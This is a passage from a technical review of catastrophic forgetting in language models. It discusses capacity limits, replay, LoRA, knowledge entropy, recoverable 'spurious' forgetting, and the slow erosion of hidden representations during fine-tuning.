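Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models from scratch, with nominal sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into ordinary text. In both tasks, 100 randomly chosen tokens stood for the numbers 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a label after two of these tokens showed whether the first number was smaller. In modular addition, the token after the pair stood for the last two digits of the sum. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model could not pass by memorising the answers. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

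Larger models learned rarer versions of the tasks. In a separate run of the comparison task, the researchers kept the total number of examples fixed but delivered them in bursts up to 100 batches apart. Longer gaps led to higher loss, which the theory predicts if the model forgets between bursts.

Huang and colleagues looked for interference by comparing gradients at the neurons most involved in the comparison task, all in the first feed-forward layer. They took the gradient of the loss on all 10,000 examples as the task direction and measured its cosine with the gradient from the unrelated text in each batch. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine averaged 0.10 with a spread of 0.09. In the one-billion-parameter model, it averaged less than 0.0001 with a spread of 0.02. They conclude that unrelated text interferes with the task in the small model and hardly at all in the large one.

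The average of 0.10 is weak evidence for that, because a positive average means the unrelated text would have helped with the task on average. The spread is more relevant, because large swings from batch to batch can drown out the signal from a few rare examples. However, chance would produce part of the narrowing, since each of these neurons has 192 inputs in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger one. If the researchers compared the same number of neurons in both models, random gradients would have cosines about 3.3 times smaller in the larger model. The measured spread was about 4.5 times smaller. The comparison also used raw gradients, not the updates that AdamW computed from them.

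Still, the training results and the theory together make it plausible that a shortage of capacity causes updates for other texts to overwrite what a model has learned about a rare task. This would explain why Eichin and colleagues found weaker opposition to memorised texts in larger Pythia models. It also implies that showing a rare task more often can substitute for a larger model, since both help the model retain the task's features. Huang and colleagues present their account as complementary to other explanations of why size helps, and they did not test heavily trained models, where a shortage of capacity should matter most.

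### Replay and the limit set by capacity

*Forgetting in Language Models* tests heavily trained models directly. The researchers trained two versions of a model with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish and measured how much English each forgot.

During fine-tuning, they used a form of replay that needs no stored data. A frozen copy of the original model generated text, and a penalty discouraged the new model from changing its predictions on that text. The total loss was

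$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}(v)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(v)$ are the probabilities that the old and new models assign to token $v$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models make the same predictions, and it is averaged over positions in the replayed text. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

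With replay, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. For the heavily trained model, doing better at one language meant doing worse at the other, and changing $\lambda$ only shifted the balance between them. When the penalty was strong, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less.

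The researchers attribute the trade-off to a lack of spare capacity. They inferred this from model size, training length and loss, and did not measure how much information the models held. Another experiment supports the inference. The small model still could not reach a low loss on both English and Spanish when they trained it to convergence on the two mixed together. Since neither language came first, the order of training can't explain that result. But long pretraining might also make a model more fragile in ways unrelated to storage, and the fine-tuning results alone do not rule this out.

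In most of the other experiments, replay removed nearly all the forgetting. A model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when it also trained on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself. Replay adds no parameters, so the model must have had room for all four tasks from the start. Across a range of model sizes and training lengths, replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing the model's size did.

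The researchers also fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that begins a document, the model produced text resembling its pretraining data, including a scientific abstract, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. Replaying such text with the KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

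Text from another model's training data worked equally well with the KL penalty, but ordinary next-token training on it made forgetting worse than no replay. This is probably because next-token training taught the model new text, while the penalty only discouraged changes from its old predictions. On text the model generated itself, the two methods have the same average gradient, but next-token training is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer.

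The learning rate also affected forgetting. The researchers trained 6-million-parameter models on English and then on Spanish, bringing every model to the same loss in each language. The models forgot least with a high learning rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning. But halving an already low fine-tuning rate brought little further benefit and doubled the number of steps. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and finish much sooner without forgetting much more. These comparisons are also evidence against capacity as the main cause, because the learning rate changes how much a model forgets without changing how much it can hold.

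### The dispute over LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to each weight matrix, formed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a typical rank of 16, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1 per cent of the number in the full matrix. One might expect such a constrained update to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

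Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on code and on mathematics. After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3 per cent on a programming test and averaged 54.5 per cent across three tests of common sense and school science. LoRA with a rank of 256 learned less, scoring 22.4 per cent on programming, but forgot less, averaging 61.7 per cent on the other three tests. On mathematical text, the two methods forgot about equally, and full fine-tuning learned much more. The researchers conclude that LoRA may offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

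*Forgetting in Language Models* reports that a 205-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning but forgot more, the opposite of what Biderman and colleagues found for forgetting. The researchers used the same low learning rate for every method, whereas Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each one and found LoRA very sensitive to such settings. The newer result may therefore reflect a poor setting for LoRA, but it still shows that learning less does not guarantee forgetting less.

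In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues largely reconcile the two findings. LoRA usually forgot less in their experiments, even when both methods learned the new task equally well, but some choices of learning rate and scaling made it forget more. They traced the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in a weight matrix that resemble none of the original ones. Shrinking these directions after training recovered much of the lost ability to predict pretraining text and barely affected performance on the new task. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA still caused a substantial drop in the original skills, and a penalty on changes to important weights recovered about 4 percentage points.

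A shortage of capacity does not easily explain forgetting under LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains added ones, so removing the added weights restores the old model exactly. The added weights also provide storage of their own, at least 2 bits per trainable parameter in one Qwen model according to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026). When such a model forgets, the added weights have disturbed the computation that uses the original weights, which remain intact.

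### Knowledge entropy

An earlier line of work suggested that models lose usable room as pretraining goes on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, treated each feed-forward layer as a collection of memory vectors that the layer adds together in varying amounts. They averaged the size of these amounts over many tokens and calculated

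$$H = -\sum_{l}\sum_{i} p_{l,i}\,\log p_{l,i}$$

where $p_{l,i}$ is the share of layer $l$'s total activity that goes to vector $i$. Four vectors in equal use give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them takes 97 per cent of the activity and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17.

Knowledge entropy fell throughout pretraining in OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. When the researchers trained checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts mixed with invented passages from Chang and colleagues, later checkpoints learned less of the new material and forgot more of their old skills. Entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. These correlations prove little on their own, because anything that changes steadily during pretraining would correlate with both. Chang and colleagues had found that later checkpoints gained as much from each exposure as earlier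 ones, but their checkpoints continued training on ordinary text rather than biomedical abstracts.

Kim and colleagues therefore scaled up the weights that activate the less active half of the memory vectors in the final checkpoint. The model then generally learned more and forgot less, while making these vectors even less active had the opposite effect. The altered model still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same scaling tended to harm earlier checkpoints. The results suggest that updates can concentrate in the most active part of a model while other parts are barely used, so the capacity in use can run short well before the model is full.

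### Forgetting in models with ample room

O'Neill and colleagues found that a large model can forget most of what it was taught even when it has little to learn, which we would not expect if a shortage of capacity were the usual cause of forgetting. They taught a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters twenty invented facts in turn. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 8 billion bits. Even if each fact took 200 bits, all twenty would need only 4,000, or one two-millionth of the total. A completely full model would have to overwrite no more than that, and it could overwrite any of its contents. Yet after training on repeated statements, the model could answer almost no questions about the earlier facts. It did much better with varied examples, even though they contain more text to absorb.

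Overwriting in its simplest form does not fully explain the remaining losses either. O'Neill and colleagues trained a separate LoRA addition for each fact, with a penalty to make the additions act on perpendicular input directions. The average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts rose only from 44.4 to 46.7 per cent. However, the overlap was already tiny without the penalty, and it measures only the inputs that the additions respond to, so it would not detect conflicts between their effects on the output.

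Studies of fine-tuning at larger scales also find that larger models don't reliably forget less. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot catastrophically under some training settings and little or nothing under others, with similar gains on the new task. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most of the abilities it tested, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources. That comparison pooled different model families, so differences in how developers trained them could have hidden a modest effect of size.

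Capacity therefore seems to set a minimum amount of forgetting, which matters most for small models after very long training, or when there is a lot to learn. Most of the forgetting that researchers have measured in fine-tuning is well above that minimum, since replay or a better learning rate can remove it without enlarging the model.

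## The view that forgotten knowledge is often only hidden

If forgetting is often only lost access, recall should be able to return without the model seeing the facts again.

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* provided early evidence for this view in language models. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) found that a different prompt could restore abilities that a model seemed to have lost. A prompt doesn't change any weights, so unless it gives the solution away, the model must still have had what it needed for the task.

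### Recall that returns after a little training

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) called this "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. To test the idea, they trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six attributes each, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they next fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within the first 150 of 62,500 steps.

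To test whether the knowledge had survived, the researchers took checkpoints from this last stage, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves had no facts in common, so the extra training could restore the model's ability to answer such questions without teaching it the facts being tested. Accuracy on the held-out half was nearly 100 per cent for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and 96 per cent for the checkpoint at the end of training on the new people. Without the extra training, that final model answered 11 per cent of the old questions correctly.

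Zheng and colleagues formally define forgetting as spurious when the loss on the old task rises sharply and further training on data that shares no knowledge with that task returns the loss to its earlier value. By that definition, most of the forgetting in their experiment was spurious, but the last few percentage points were not.

They attribute the collapse to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as the earlier fine-tuning had, which suggests that these steps were undoing it. Freezing the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. Replaying a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77 per cent.

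The researchers also report that training a Llama-2 chat model on ten examples of complete obedience cut its safety score from 100 per cent to 0, and that training it on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because refusing is a single behaviour that a model might learn from ten examples even if it had retained nothing from its safety training. Giving the same ten refusals to a model without safety training would test this.

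### Restoring a task from inside the model

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) restored a model's lost abilities by editing its internal states. When a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt, certain attention heads pass on a signal about which task to perform. The researchers added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect on the correct answer to get a "function vector" for the task.

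The researchers fine-tuned several language models on a series of tasks and tested them on others, including HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. In one setting, adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag to the fine-tuned model's internal states raised the model's HellaSwag score by 7.3 points on average. In another, subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The researchers conclude that new tasks overshadow old ones without overwriting them. The gains are somewhat inflated, because they tried each edit at five layers and reported the best result.

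Scores sometimes recovered without any edit. In one series, a Llama-2 model's score on an object-counting test fell to 67 per cent of its original value, then rose to 122 per cent two tasks later. The model might have learned something useful for counting from those two tasks, so the rebound doesn't prove that the old ability had survived.

Information can also remain in a network's internal features after its outputs stop using it. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes experiments that trained a new linear classifier on the frozen features of networks that had learned a series of tasks. Replaying a little old data kept the old categories separable in the features, but keeping the network's own outputs accurate required far more. In pretrained networks, the features hardly degraded.

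### Collapse, recovery and erosion

In most of these tests, the researchers brought the knowledge back with a prompt, an edit or extra training. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) reported a case in which recall began to return by itself. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on 100 news articles in a fixed, repeating order. During the second round, the loss on the first article rose until the model reached about the 60th article, then fell. By the time the model saw the first article again, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The recovery did not happen when they shuffled the order on each round, so it depended on a repeating sequence.

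Palit and colleagues found that a model could regain recall of old facts while training only on new ones. They trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for group A and the other for group B. Once the model knew all the facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

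In a version of the model with feed-forward layers, recall of group A's facts fell to 53 per cent by step 30, recovered to 93 per cent as the model learned the new facts, and then declined to about 75 per cent. In a version with only attention layers, recall fell to 12 per cent. Even then, 86 per cent of the old facts still had the correct answer ranked first among the answers in their own half, so most of the failures occurred because an answer from the other half ranked higher.

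The collapse depended on where the new answers came from. When the researchers drew the new people's answers from both halves, recall declined slowly and steadily, and in the version with feed-forward layers it was still 94 per cent after 1,000 steps.

### A memory with three ingredients

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory that stores each fact as a key and a value. The key for fact $i$ is

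$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a unit vector common to all the keys, $e_i$ is a random unit vector specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the common part. In a language model, the common part might come from wording such as "The hometown of … is", and the specific part from the person's name. The value is one of 32 tokens, which the researchers again split into two halves.

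The memory has two weight matrices with a normalisation step between them:

$$h_i = W_1 k_i,\qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_2\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state, $d$ is its number of dimensions, and $p_i$ is the list of probabilities for the 32 tokens. Normalisation gives every hidden state the same length, so only its direction affects the output. Transformers have normalisation layers throughout.

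This small memory reproduces the collapse, recovery and erosion only when its keys have a common part, the new answers are concentrated in one half of the vocabulary, and it uses normalisation.

### Why the old facts move together

By the outer-product rule for a linear layer, each new fact $b$ writes its error $\delta_b$ into $W_1$ along its own key, which moves the hidden state of every overlapping key. With $n$ new facts and very small steps, the hidden state of an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

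$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error on the new facts. The approximation works because the random parts of the keys are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. In the researchers' simulations, with 128 dimensions and $\alpha = 0.5$, the overlap is typically between 0.42 and 0.58, and the deviations largely cancel when summed over many new facts.

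The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift.

The shift hides old facts only if it favors some answers over others. At the start of fine-tuning, the memory spreads its predictions for the new keys over both halves of the vocabulary, but the correct answers are all in one half. The errors on individual facts favor different answers, and those differences tend to cancel, leaving a push toward the half with the new answers. When the researchers drew the new answers from the whole vocabulary, the old states still moved nearly as far, but the push toward that half was a tenth as strong and recall did not collapse.

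Suppose the part of the hidden state that is specific to an old fact puts the correct answer 4 logits ahead of its strongest rival in the other half, and a hidden state pointing entirely along the shift would put the rival 3 logits ahead. If the shift is as long as the specific part, normalisation multiplies both leads by 0.71, and the correct answer leads by only 0.7. If the shift is twice as long, normalisation multiplies the specific part's lead by 0.45 and the shift's by 0.89, and the correct answer trails by 0.9. If the shift changes the logits of all the answers in the old fact's own half equally, their order doesn't change. At the worst point in the simulations, the memory recalled 17 per cent of group A's facts, but it still ranked the correct answer first within its half for 93 per cent.

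### Why normalisation reverses the shift

Let $s$ be the length of the common shift and $\sigma$ the length of the part of a new fact's hidden state that is specific to it. Each part can help or hurt the correct answer. A part's margin, written $\gamma$, is the logit it gives the correct answer minus the average logit it gives to the answers the model currently predicts. After normalisation, the total margin is

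$$\gamma = \sqrt d\;\frac{s\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}+\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{specific}}}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

Training changes $s$ in whichever direction increases this margin, and the overlap between keys scales the speed by $\alpha$. Differentiating with respect to $s$, with the two component margins held fixed, gives Palit and colleagues' equation for the shift:

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{specific}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

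The equation assumes that $s$ and $\sigma$ are the same for all new facts, and it uses average margins.

Early in fine-tuning, the shared margin is positive because the shift moves probability toward the correct half of the vocabulary. The specific margin is negative because the memory assigns high probability to wrong answers about the new facts. Both terms make $s$ grow. A longer shift makes the specific part smaller after normalisation, which helps as long as that part favours a wrong answer.

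The shared margin soon falls to nearly zero, because the shift can't help the memory choose among answers in the correct half. The memory slowly learns the new facts one by one, and the specific margin becomes positive. The shift now scales down a correct signal, so training shrinks the shift. The old and new facts share these weights, so the shift also shrinks for the old facts, and many of them become readable again.

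The collapse comes before the recovery because the model quickly learns what the new facts have in common. With $n$ new facts, each fact's own error affects its hidden state with a weight of $1/n$, while the average error affects it with a weight of $\alpha$. For 128 new facts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the second weight is 64 times the first.

Without normalisation, the equation reduces to $\dot s = \alpha\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}$. This has no term that reverses the shift once the new facts have been learned, and in the simulations recall of the old facts collapsed permanently. Even with normalisation, the recovery is incomplete, partly because the force that shrinks the shift fades as the errors on the new facts vanish, and partly because the output matrix $W_2$ keeps some of its bias toward the new answers. When the researchers froze $W_2$ during fine-tuning, recall recovered to 61 per cent,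 compared with 56 per cent otherwise.

Under this explanation, when the collapse ends depends on how well the model has learned the new facts, not on the number of training steps. In the attention-only transformer, the low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100 depending on the learning rate and batch size, but in each case the model recalled between 36 and 44 per cent of the new facts at that point. The figure was 89 per cent when there were only 125 new people, so recall of the new facts is only a rough guide to when the shift will reverse.

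### Removing the common shift

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation in their transformers by splitting the change in each old fact's logits into the average change over all of group A's facts about the same attribute and the remainder. Subtracting the average removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward layers, this raised recall at the low point from 53 to 99 per cent. Keeping only the average produced a shallower collapse than in the trained model, so the remainder also contributed to the collapse.

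The same subtraction is impractical in a pretrained language model, where old facts appear in many wordings, so the researchers edited the weights instead. Any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products, called singular components, ordered by size. If the new facts push the weights in a common direction, that direction should dominate the largest component of the update early in fine-tuning.

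They tested this on OLMo 2 1B, which has about one billion weights. The model recalled 87 per cent of the 422 old facts, which were real ones such as the makers of products and the citizenship of people. They then fine-tuned it on facts about 250 invented people, to whom they randomly assigned real employers, cities, countries and languages. In a separate run, they used 1,415 facts about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. In both runs, they chose new answers that did not share a first token with any old answer.

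Researchers copied the model at various points in training and removed the largest component of the total update from each of the copy's 112 internal weight matrices. As a control, they subtracted a random outer product of the same size.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | After removing the largest component | After removing a random one | New facts recalled | After removing the largest component |
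|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

At step 400, the edit restored about two thirds of the lost recall in the run on invented people and three quarters in the run on products. The edit couldn't have supplied the answers itself, so the edited weights must still have contained them.

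The edit also removed some of what the model had learned about the new facts, but it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. The researchers compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of the new facts. In the product run, when that share was 34 per cent, the edited model recalled 88 per cent of the old facts, compared with 73 per cent for the unedited model.

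The random control is less informative. A random direction in a large matrix is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so removing it would probably have little effect whatever the cause of forgetting. Removing the second- or third-largest component of the update would be a stronger test of whether the largest one is special.

### Invented people and real products

Old facts began to return during training on invented people, but not during training on products. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to how much a name suggests about the answer. An invented person's name gives no clue to a randomly chosen employer. The common shift can help the model reach the right set of answers, but not choose among them. But a product's name often shows the kind of product, and a car model's name suggests the carmaker.

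The equation for the shift accounts for the difference. Once the specific margin is positive, the shift settles at the length where the two terms cancel:

$$s^* = \sigma\,\frac{\gamma_{\text{shared}}}{\gamma_{\text{specific}}}$$

For invented people, the shared margin and $s^*$ both fall to nearly zero. For products, the features that the names share keep helping the model predict the answer, so the shared margin stays positive and there is no training pressure to remove the shift. The features that make new facts easier to learn may therefore keep old facts hidden.

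The explanation is plausible, but the two runs differed in other ways. The product run covered a single relation and 407 manufacturers, while the invented people had four attributes and 66 possible answers. The product names were also real, so the model may have seen some of them before. One test would be to reassign the manufacturers to the products at random, which would break the link between name and answer while leaving everything else the same. If the explanation is right, recall of the old facts should then recover.

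Recovery also doesn't mean the model forgets less. At step 400, it recalled 38 per cent of the old facts after training on invented people, compared with 55 per cent after training on products.

### How common this kind of forgetting is

Palit and colleagues built some of the conditions for the collapse into their data by choosing new answers from a region of the vocabulary that the old facts did not use. They tested only one pretrained model, and they describe their associative memory as deliberately extreme. They expect the recovery to be weaker on real data, although they think the collapse may be more general.

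Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one form of lost task alignment, but their mechanism probably doesn't explain Zheng and colleagues' results either. Zheng and colleagues drew the attributes of old and new people from the same lists, so the new answers were not concentrated in one region. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, new answers that were spread out in this way led only to gradual forgetting. Spurious forgetting therefore seems to have more than one cause.

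Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested a simpler kind of shift in 14 pairs of released models, most of them a base model and a version trained further on instructions, mathematics or code. In every pair, giving each token a fixed bonus or penalty recovered less than 10 per cent of the lost accuracy in predicting web text. Also adjusting the model's overall confidence raised this to as much as 36 per cent, but only to about 1 per cent for the models trained on mathematics, which had lost the most accuracy.

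The result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning mainly makes a model favor certain words everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the common shift, which Palit and colleagues measured separately for each attribute and only on questions about facts. A correction that is the same for all text would not remove a shift that depends on the kind of question. Yang also adjusted only the 4,096 most frequent tokens, which probably exclude many names.

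Repairs to the weights give mixed evidence about where the damage lies. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Their repair kept the largest components of the update and removed the many small ones, roughly the opposite of what Palit and colleagues did. Where a score had dropped by at least three percentage points, the repair recovered 81 per cent of the drop on average. A weighted average of the old and new weights recovered 76 per cent, so much of the benefit may come from making the update smaller. The selective repair preserved more of the improvements on other benchmarks, 73 per cent compared with 56 per cent for averaging.

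The two results can both be right, because the role of the largest component changes during training. In Palit and colleagues' attention-only transformer, the effect that removing this component had on the old facts had a cosine of 0.75 with the common shift when recall was lowest, but only 0.22 after 1,200 steps. By the end of a long fine-tuning run, the largest components may mostly encode the new task.

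### Slow erosion

The common shift is still interference, since updates for new facts raise the loss on old ones while recall collapses. In Palit and colleagues' model, those updates hide the old facts if the facts move together and erase them if they move apart.

Subtracting the common shift from the movement of an old fact's hidden state leaves a drift specific to that fact, which comes from small, random overlaps between the fact's key and the new keys. No term pulls the drift back, so it accumulates as long as the new facts produce errors. It also moves old facts toward particular wrong answers. When the memory got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* likewise attributes forgetting after factual fine-tuning to interference between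 facts with similar meanings.

The facts in group B show that erosion can occur without a collapse. Their answers were in the same half of the vocabulary as the answers to the new facts, so the common shift had little effect on them. But in the associative memory, recall of the group B facts declined steadily as the new facts were learned, and removing the shift barely improved it.

Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent this loss. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of every update while the associative memory was training, group A's facts never collapsed and the memory still learned the new ones. But after 5,000 steps it recalled 45 per cent of the old facts, compared with 51 per cent after ordinary training. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts in every batch raised recall of the other old facts from 17 to 50 per cent at the low point, but only from 54 to 62 per cent at the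 end of training.

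## When hidden knowledge is lost for good

Researchers can bring hidden knowledge back with a prompt, an edit or brief retraining, but they have usually done so when the model had not trained for long since it last showed that knowledge. If fine-tuning continues, the model may lose it altogether. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied how long hidden knowledge lasts and what destroys it. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar whose rules they knew in full, then fine-tuned the models on text that no longer used some of those rules.

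### A grammar with deleted rules

The grammar has 24 symbols. Each rule replaces one symbol with an ordered pair of symbols, and four rounds of replacement turn a single starting symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible replacements at each level. These six pairs work like synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols at the same level, so there is only one way to trace a sequence back to its starting symbol.

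The transformers had 12.6 million weights and trained for a million steps on fresh sequences. The researchers then deleted three of the six replacements for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only the remaining three. Fine-tuning did not explicitly penalize the deleted rules or introduce new ones.

Luo and colleagues measured behaviour by letting the model write sequences and counting how often it used a deleted rule. They measured the internal representation by replacing one kept rule in a sequence with a deleted synonym and comparing the hidden states with and without the swap. If the model still treats the two as synonyms, the states are nearly identical. They also measured how well the model predicted the last token of a sequence when deleted rules appeared only earlier in it, a task that requires understanding the deleted rules but not writing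 them.

The share of deleted rules in the sequences the model generated quickly fell from half to almost nothing. The model suppressed the lowest-level rules first, and the time to suppress rules at level $\ell$ grew roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of replacements kept per symbol. When three were kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues suggest that deleting a higher-level rule changes the next-token probabilities less and so produces a weaker gradient. This explanation is incomplete because a linear approximation of the network reproduced the timing only at the lowest level.

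The hidden states for deleted and kept synonyms stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more steps. Meanwhile, the model still predicted almost as well as possible from contexts containing deleted rules, so it was using those rules to interpret text even after it had stopped generating text with them. Much later, the hidden states moved apart, and the predictions got worse at about the same time. The runs lasted up to ten million steps, ten times as long as pretraining.

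### Steady gradients and accumulated noise

The learning rate offers a way to find out what caused the late loss. With Adam's rescaling, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If the gradient keeps the same sign, $t$ steps move the weight a distance of about $\eta t$. If the sign varies at random from batch to batch, most of the movement cancels and the typical distance is $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a distance $D$ is therefore

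$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

For a distance of 0.01, this gives:

| Learning rate | Steps under a steady gradient | Steps under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Lowering the learning rate tenfold makes a given change in the weights take 10 times as many steps if a steady gradient drives it, and 100 times as many if noise does.

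Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against steps times the learning rate, as expected for a steady gradient. The curves for the hidden states coincided only when plotted against steps times the square of the rate, as expected for noise. Late in fine-tuning, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also scaled with steps times the square of the rate, growing roughly as $\sqrt{t}$.

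A second test was meant to remove the average gradient and leave only the noise. Once a wrong token's logit was more than 8 below the highest one, the loss excluded that token, so training stopped pushing it down. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the hidden states changed on the same schedule as before. Continued suppression therefore did not cause the loss of the representation. The modified loss may still leave other steady gradients, so the evidence that noise is the cause comes mainly from the learning-rate results.

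The researchers also changed how far the weights could drift. One method pulls each weight back toward its pretrained value $\theta_0$ after every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0-\theta)$$

Weight decay works like the pull toward the old weights $\theta_0$, but with zero as the target. Acting alone, either one brings the weights close to its target in about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Neither changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules. A strong enough pull toward the old weights preserved the representation for the whole run, and a weak one made it last longer. Weight decay made the representation disappear sooner if it acted faster than the noise would have. Suppressing a behaviour thus seems to require only a small movement of the weights, much smaller than the movement needed to destroy the representation behind it.

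Earlier theory had predicted drift of this kind. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) showed that random sampling of training examples can make hidden representations drift in a simple linear network. Noise can also move the weights in a consistent direction. Work reviewed in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) found that, among equally good settings of the weights, noise in plain gradient descent pushes toward those where the loss is flatter. The speed of this movement should also fall with the square of the learning rate, so the scaling alone does not show that the drift is undirected, although the drift's growth as $\sqrt{t}$ suggests that it mostly is.

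### Why aimless movement does damage

A shortage of capacity can't easily explain this loss. The fine-tuning text used a subset of the rules the model already knew, so the model had almost nothing new to store.

Updates at right angles to a text's gradient can still damage the model's memory of that text. The simplest account of overwriting leaves out this damage because its dot-product rule ignores curvature, so it can't explain permanent loss. Near a minimum of the loss on the old text, moving the weights a distance $D$ in any direction raises that loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hD^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If the updates act as random noise, $D^2$ grows as $\eta^2 t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the number of steps. The damage therefore keeps growing even if the updates don't oppose the old text on average. This probably explains how a memory can survive thousands of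 unrelated updates but not millions.

Palit and colleagues describe an erosion of individual facts that has a different source, the errors on new facts. Luo and colleagues' main experiment had no new facts or rules, so it can't show which source matters more in ordinary fine-tuning. Repeating the learning-rate comparison while teaching a model new facts would help separate their effects.

### Two languages and a code model

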